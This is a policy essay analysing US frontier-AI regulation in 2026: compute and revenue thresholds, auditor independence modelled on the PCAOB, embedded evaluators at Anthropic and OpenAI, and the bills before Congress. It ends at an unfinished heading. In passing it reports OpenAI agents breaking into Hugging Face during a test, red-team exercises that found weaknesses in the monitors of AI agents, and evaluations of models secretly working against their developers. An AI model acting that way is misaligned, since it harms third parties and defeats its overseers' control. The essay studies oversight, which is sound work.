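The EU's compute threshold became a subject of argument in Washington in the autumn of 2026 because of a proposal Anthropic had published in June. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion.

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company told Reuters the draft represented the proposals in its framework. The next day David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that some of the draft's ideas could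 be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks complained in September that the leading companies wanted outside evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). On 30 November he said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times too low, because leading models now take about 10^27. He added that the costs would burden smaller developers most, while richer ones would absorb them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) does not name the proposal, but the number and his October post suggest he meant Anthropic's draft.

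Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. His figure of 10^27 is twice the largest run Epoch has identified, but it is believable given how little developers disclose. Even the run Epoch identified is 50 times larger than 10^25, which supports his point almost as well.

His conclusion about start-ups is much weaker, because it leaves out the second half of Anthropic's test. A company with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework's rules as applying only to the largest developers. With that financial test in place, the compute threshold only needs to exclude companies that sell a lot of AI but don't train large models themselves, and a low number does that well enough. If Congress dropped the financial test and kept 10^25, Sacks's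 warning would be correct.

The framework adjusts its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, but AI revenue is growing far faster than prices. As the market grows, more companies will cross any fixed revenue threshold, including some whose models are well behind the leaders. Anthropic's own idea of a large company has already changed, since it suggested a threshold of around $100 million in an earlier proposal.

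The power to update the numbers is therefore important, and the draft seems to fall short of the framework on this point. The framework calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. But in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called rule-making power in the draft "almost nonexistent". Without that power, only Congress could raise a threshold that had become too low. Sacks could have made a better case by asking for a way to change the number instead of attacking it.

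### Enacting, administering and updating a threshold

A threshold that combines compute with revenue is the easiest to enact. California, New York and Illinois have adopted one, and legislators elsewhere can copy the text. The compute test makes the law look technical and neutral, and the revenue test exempts most start-ups, which removes many potential opponents. No jurisdiction covered so far has enacted a frontier law that relies on company size alone.

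Revenue is the easiest threshold to administer, because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities, and officials can read them without knowing machine learning. Research spending is the next easiest, though officials would have to decide what counts as AI research. Developers can easily estimate the compute they use, but it is hard for anyone else to verify. Capability tests require the most skill and the closest access to the model, and few governments have enough people who can run them.

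A capability standard is in principle the easiest to keep current, because "expert help with a biological weapon" means the same thing whatever the size of the model. But the tests behind the standard go out of date as models improve, so officials have to keep writing new ones. Compute thresholds have been the easiest to enact, but they age fastest and so are among those that most need updating. Financial thresholds age more slowly.

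A law could raise its compute threshold automatically, for example fivefold every year, so that nobody has to lobby for each change. The risk is that the threshold rises faster than the compute used to train models. Epoch AI expects that growth in training compute may slow after 2027, because longer training runs have supplied about a third of it and developers can't keep lengthening them. If growth fell to threefold a year while the threshold kept rising fivefold, a threshold that began at a fifth of the largest run would overtake it in just over three years, and the law would then cover no new models.

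Legislatures are too slow to make every threshold change themselves, and they tend not to plan for thresholds becoming outdated. LawAI predicted that California would leave an updating mechanism out of its law unless someone championed one, and the mechanism in SB 53 was cut in September 2025. Giving an agency the power to update the threshold is better, but the agency may not use it. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act but has not done so.

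The power to change the threshold is best given to an agency that receives developers' compute figures and has staff who test models, within limits set by the legislature. The statute could state the threshold's purpose, such as covering every developer within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and cap how far the agency may move the number in one year. The agency should have to publish a decision with reasons every year, even if it changes nothing. Otherwise it could leave an outdated threshold in place without explanation, and the companies that benefit would not have to do anything to keep it.

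Raising the threshold should be harder than lowering it. Companies that would be freed from duties will lobby for a higher threshold, while the public will hardly notice the loss of protection. To raise it, the agency should have to show that the models it would release from the rules no longer pose the risks that justified covering them. The agency also needs a quick way to cover a single dangerous model below the threshold, subject to appeal, because the model could spread before the annual review.

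## Independent auditors: accounting reform and frontier AI compared

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028, and the companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire one. Similarly, US federal law has required outside audits of companies that sell shares to the public since the 1930s. The auditors of those companies regulated themselves until Congress ended that arrangement in 2002.

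### How accountants lost self-regulation

Before 2002, the accountants' professional association wrote the standards for audits, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. In January 2002, Deloitte published a favourable review of Arthur Andersen, although Andersen's client Enron had gone bankrupt a month earlier after hiding billions of dollars of debt. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron's managers.

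Congress was already considering accounting reform when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs. A month later the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

Most of the act's rules for auditors are restrictions. An auditor can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge of the audit has to hand over after five years. Independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures the auditor checks, now hire the auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors, which the profession had previously done itself.

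### The accounting board and its inspections

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The SEC appoints the board's five members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff preparing in case PCAOB is eliminated*. Only two of the five may be accountants. Any firm that audits an American public company must register with the board, which can fine the firm, revoke its registration or bar individual accountants.

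Most of the board's money comes from a yearly fee on public companies and brokers. Auditors therefore can't withhold their regulator's funding, and Congress doesn't vote on its budget. But the SEC can cut the budget, so the arrangement, like the CFPB's, protects the board much better from Congress than from the president's appointees.

The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most of the others every three years. Inspectors look at how the whole firm is run, including how it pays its partners, and examine the files of particular audits. The National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* puts the number at 50 to 60 audits a year for each of the four biggest firms. Inspectors pick the audits most likely to have gone wrong, such as those of companies that have just made a complicated acquisition. The board publishes the faults in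 individual audits without naming the client. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year, which gives firms a strong reason to act but withholds those criticisms from investors.

The best evidence that inspections work comes from comparing foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Some countries, including China, long refused to let it inspect their audit firms. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups, looking only at auditors of companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied the gradual introduction of inspections in the United States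 and found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings afterwards, which would be expected if investors trusted the figures more.

Neither study measures audit quality directly, but they reach the same conclusion by different methods. The board's own statistics are harder to interpret because inspectors pick audits they expect to be risky. They found serious faults in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, but the drop may come from which audits they picked.

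Firms can also manipulate inspections. KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which let it revise the files beforehand. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle an SEC case over this and over cheating on internal exams.

### From the Supreme Court to the budget bill

A free-market group and a small Nevada accounting firm that inspectors had criticised challenged the board's structure. At the time, the SEC could dismiss board members only for good cause, and the president was understood to face the same limit in dismissing SEC commissioners. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It removed the board members' protection from dismissal and left everything else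 in place, as it did with the CFPB's director ten years later.

The board continued to operate, but its membership now changes with the SEC's leadership. New SEC chairs replaced most or all of its members in 2017, in 2021 and from 2025.

The first Trump White House proposed abolishing the PCAOB and moving its work into the SEC from 2022, according to Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*, but Congress ignored the plan. In 2025, with Republicans in control of both chambers, the House Financial Services Committee approved it 30 to 22 on party lines, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025), as part of the same budget bill that cut the CFPB's funding. In June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the plan could not be included in that kind of bill, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks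 to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*. An ordinary bill would in practice need 60 votes in the Senate.

Supporters said the merger would save about $771 million over ten years. Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?* gives the opposing argument that it would move the cost from companies to taxpayers. The merger would also endanger inspections abroad. China agreed in 2022 to admit PCAOB inspectors, but the agreement does not cover US government employees, so the SEC would probably have to renegotiate from the start.

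Since Congress dropped the plan, the SEC has reshaped the board on its own. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. According to the SEC (2026), the board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4%, and pay fell by 52% for the chair and 42% for the other members. In January, the SEC appointed four new members, including a chair, Jim Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the audit firm EY.

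In March the SEC began hiring for its own group to investigate auditors. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), written by lawyers in The National Law Review, takes this as a sign that the main enforcement role might move to the SEC. The PCAOB planned to close its office for investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it has not stopped enforcing, and in November it set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

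The board has therefore fared much better than the CFPB, which has almost stopped bringing cases. This may be partly because both parties voted to create the board. Investors and audit firms also need audits that foreign markets will accept, and a president who dislikes regulation gains little from widespread false accounting.

### What a frontier AI audit would examine

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed public rules. AI developers have no equivalent rules, so any proposal for AI audits has to specify what the auditor examines and how certain the findings can be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It would have auditors check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice elsewhere. The audit would cover the whole company, including models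 used only internally, because an outsider can test one model thoroughly and still miss a badly protected server or a board that ignores warnings.

They grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the suggested minimum for frontier AI |
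| 2 | How well the company manages its risks, with more private information and less reliance on its word | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The same for the full range of systems and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

At the higher levels, auditors need to see the model's internals, training records, how computing power is allocated and minutes of decisions, and to interview staff privately. Some of this information is valuable to rivals and spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. A developer can update its model the week after an audit, whereas a company's accounts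 for last year stay the same.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of losing control of AI, thinks the science of auditing lags behind the discussion of it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify. This is a serious objection to pass-or-fail audits but a weaker one to giving outsiders access, since they can publish evidence and explain how sure they are. There are also well-established tests for many parts of security, such as who can copy a model's weights.

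### METR inside Anthropic

For years, outside groups have tested models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's programme to GPT-4. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on 15 October. Six people from METR have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted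 material.

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The companies and evaluators bargained hard over these terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, though Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks.

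METR published its first results under the new terms on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A developer that could block unwelcome findings would be unlikely to let METR publish that one.

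According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could list the kinds of evidence missing, so readers know its conclusion and know that they can't check it. Shareholders reading an auditor's opinion are in roughly the same position, except that they can rely on the PCAOB to look at some of the files.

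### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It described them as supporting its promises under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ, as the passages quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, make clear:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
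| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff tell it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
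| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

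OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to expand the arrangements.

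The criticism is fair, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes it most forcefully, though the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. A short list of approved staff matters more than a short visit, because the people most worried about a problem may not be on the list. Thezvi also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An Illinois auditor will have to check this, so the agreements, though useful as research, would not satisfy the Illinois law.

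Payment creates less of a conflict of interest at METR than in ordinary auditing. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Anthropic says that its evaluators must not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI has generally offered to pay outside testers regardless of what they find, and some have declined the money. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so its work for OpenAI looks more like a supplier's than an auditor's.

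These arrangements have exposed problems. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at each company, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents for misbehavior and found new weaknesses in both. Either company can still end its arrangement or choose a less demanding evaluator next time.

### Licensed private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) goes further and proposes that the government license several private bodies to do most of the regulating. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify that the developer met a higher standard of care. In return, the developer could not be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for harm, when a customer misused its model. It would remain liable for harm that did not come from misuse.

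Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, gives two main reasons for avoiding a single government regulator. First, he expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year, while an agency can take longer than that to write a rule. Second, a central regulator would control a technology that affects almost every business and a great deal of speech, and whoever won the next election would inherit that control. Several licensed bodies could try different methods, and the government could compare the results. They could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking competition law if they share it directly.

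Recent experience partly supports the case for private bodies. California's definition of a reportable incident was out of date within seven months, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed how hard it is to tell a security decision from a political one. But the government would still license the private bodies, so a hostile president could pressure them through their licences. Private bodies are also not always quick. Europe delayed its rules for high-risk AI largely because private standards organisations were late.

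Another difficulty is that the scheme is voluntary. Developers benefit from protection against lawsuits only if they expect to lose them, and few people have yet won damages from a developer for a customer's misuse. In 2019 Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a compulsory version, in which the government sets the safety outcome and every developer has to buy supervision from a licensed private regulator. Developers could not stay out of this version, but they could still pick the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had official recognition, competed for business and took their fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Before 2008 they gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that later collapsed.

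### Who pays, who is qualified and who checks the auditors

The best test of client-paid auditing was in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants. Half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some measurements. Auditors under the old system reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

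Smoke is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch. Developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, much as the Gujarat factories did. California's November proposal to have the state assign auditors would copy the most important part of the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues also call for new ways to pay auditors and a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor.

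Finding enough qualified people will be harder than changing who pays. All six signatories of the Accord need an auditor this month, and several bills in Congress would also require audits. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Large consultancies can supply staff quickly, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is already working with Anthropic, but it is unclear whether consultancy staff can challenge a developer's best engineers.

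A small market also makes it hard to punish a bad auditor. Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the number of big accounting firms from five to four. Three years later, prosecutors settled a tax shelter case with KPMG without convicting it, partly because they feared leaving only three. A government that depended on METR and two or three others would have to choose sooner between punishing an auditor and keeping enough of them in business.

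Nobody yet inspects AI auditors' work, and neither the Illinois law nor the Accord provides for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Such a body could read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report and tell the public whether it supported the conclusion. It would need some of the same scarce experts that auditors need.

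### A profession with an interest in the rules

Audit duties have an unusual advantage, because they create firms that earn money from them and so have a reason to defend them. The record of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that this helps, up to a point. The act's most expensive rule requires companies to have an auditor check their internal financial controls. Large companies have complied since 2004 despite constant complaints about the cost. But the SEC kept postponing the rule for small companies, Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, and in 2012 it gave most newly listed companies up to five years' relief. Audit firms wanted the work and still lost some of it. The pattern was similar in banking, where the 50-billion-dollar threshold moved but the duties on the largest banks stayed.

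The accounting profession's support also extends only to the audits that firms are paid for, and not to inspections of their files, which earn them nothing. The 2025 plan would have abolished the PCAOB, which carries out those inspections, but still required companies to buy audits.

Accountants have also used their influence to weaken the rules that govern them. In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, tried to stop auditors from selling most consulting services to their audit clients. The big firms lobbied Congress, whose members threatened the SEC's budget, and Levitt accepted a much weaker rule. That same year, Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $27 million for non-audit work. Congress passed the ban Levitt had wanted only after the Enron scandal.

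AI evaluators don't yet behave like this. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published proposals for private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions, all of which would make its work more demanding. People from METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so a group that argues for compulsory audits already exists before most of the laws have been passed. Donors currently fund much of the evaluators' work, and many evaluators chose it because they fear the technology. Once audits are compulsory, more of the work will go to firms that depend on developers to rehire them each year. Those firms will probably oppose repealing the Illinois audit requirement, but they will have much less reason to support an inspectorate that checks the quality of their audits.

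## The bills before the United States Congress

Congress now has several detailed proposals for regulating frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth text, which Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October, would have made blocking a model much harder.

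Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Four designs

At least two proposals for a federal regulator predate this year's incidents, but neither became law. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Senate bill from the previous Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory Energy Department testing for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

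The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft would have given CAISI its own statute, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. CAISI would also have licensed private "independent verification organizations" to check developers. In the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), Trahan's office argued that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator.

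In July the two sponsors introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as a developer gets bigger:

- Any developer of such a model must publish a report on it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year.
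- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verifier.

The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, as in Illinois. The verifier judges whether those promises are good enough, a check that no state law requires. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore be allowed to carry a lot of risk, and nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well.

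Verifiers report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved proves to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But nobody can sue a verifier over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, so the quality of its work depends heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

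The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for leaving technical methods out of the statute. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, also supports the bill but wants the government to have ways to make companies close gaps early. As written, the bill gives officials few options between a verifier's advice and an emergency order.

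Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private verifiers for the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

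The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. It could use these powers, which have no close equivalent in state law, to ban fully automated AI research.

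The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, in discussing an earlier proposal for a release gate, that such a gate can constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up with releases. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE design over MONITOR's, provided Congress funds the evaluators.

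Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluation, but evaluators could certify themselves. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to officials or evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. He considers the draft's provisions on company security and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

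Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the government had shut down its models by letter in June. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's October draft |
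|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Under secretary for AI security, in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | CAISI and the commerce secretary | Commerce Department |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; more duties with higher revenue and spending | — | — | 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget |
| Main duties | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest | Independent verification | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators | Outside evaluation by self-certified evaluators |
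| Approval before release | Not needed | Needed for advanced models | Government tests first, and the secretary can block release | Not needed |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Federal court, at the department's request |
| Liability | General law still applies; verifiers mostly immune | — | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | — |
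| State laws | Overrides state duties on transparency, audits and incidents; November revision keeps stronger laws | Keeps stronger laws | Keeps stronger laws | Overrides frontier laws and stops states from suspending models |
| Start | Emergency orders at once; most duties after a year | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months | — |
| Sunset clause | None; June draft's preemption would have ended after three years | — | — | — |

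Dashes mark details that news reports on the proposals do not give.

### What moved the debate in 2026

The June draft came out two days after Trump signed his order on frontier models, when the main worry in Washington was Mythos's hacking ability. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which shifted attention to models acting on their own. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

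Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill under which the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if an operator offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

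However, the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and systems that a company has not offered to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under that bill. The attack had little influence on the FRONTIER Act's definition, though, because the sponsors began working on the text before June.

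The attack's influence is clearer in later bills. In September Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to develop ways to find and control AI agents. The SAFE draft's rule on liability for unintended actions against third parties fits the case almost exactly, since Hugging Face had no contract covering the model that attacked it.

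Warnings from the companies added to the pressure. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress could not rush. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

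The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

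That figure is weaker evidence of a mandate for frontier rules than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers, which people oppose because of their effect on electricity bills and water as well as because of AI. A member who campaigned against a data center has not necessarily promised to vote to license AI models.

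### How preemption left the main bills

In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without offering federal rules in return. To fit the Senate's budget rules, they rewrote the ban as a condition of broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would give developers three years without state laws aimed at how they build models and, in return, give safety advocates the first federal duties on developers. People who wanted regulation were divided over this trade. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

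House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft on the day it appeared, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Two software industry groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, objected to its preemption of state law (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

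The July bill dropped the three-year limit but narrowed preemption to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so for frontier safety the sponsors had replaced temporary preemption with permanent preemption.

The July text could also have left a one-year gap. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but the federal duty to publish a framework begins a year after enactment. If the clause overrides existing state laws, as Hashim reads it, developers could have spent that year subject to neither those laws nor the federal duty. The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, so it is unclear whether it covers laws already in force.

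By 19 November, Trahan's revision and the SAFE outline would both make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Another Republican with this view, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, signed the letter against the June draft after the White House helped to kill his frontier AI bill.

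The election was probably the main reason preemption lost its role in these bills, since Democrats no longer needed Republican votes to bring a bill to the House floor. Opinion also moved far enough that Lieu, who in December 2025 was willing to let a reasonable federal standard displace state laws, now says he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. Congress also had more to override, because Illinois had enacted an audit duty and California's governor was proposing a shutdown power.

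Preemption may well return, because Democrats still need some Republican senators and the president's signature, and overriding state laws is the concession that many Republicans and companies want most. A federal minimum would cause disputes over which law is stronger. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than a federal deadline of 72 hours. But a state could have a tougher audit rule than the federal law and a narrower definition of an incident, and a court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions.

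### What could pass

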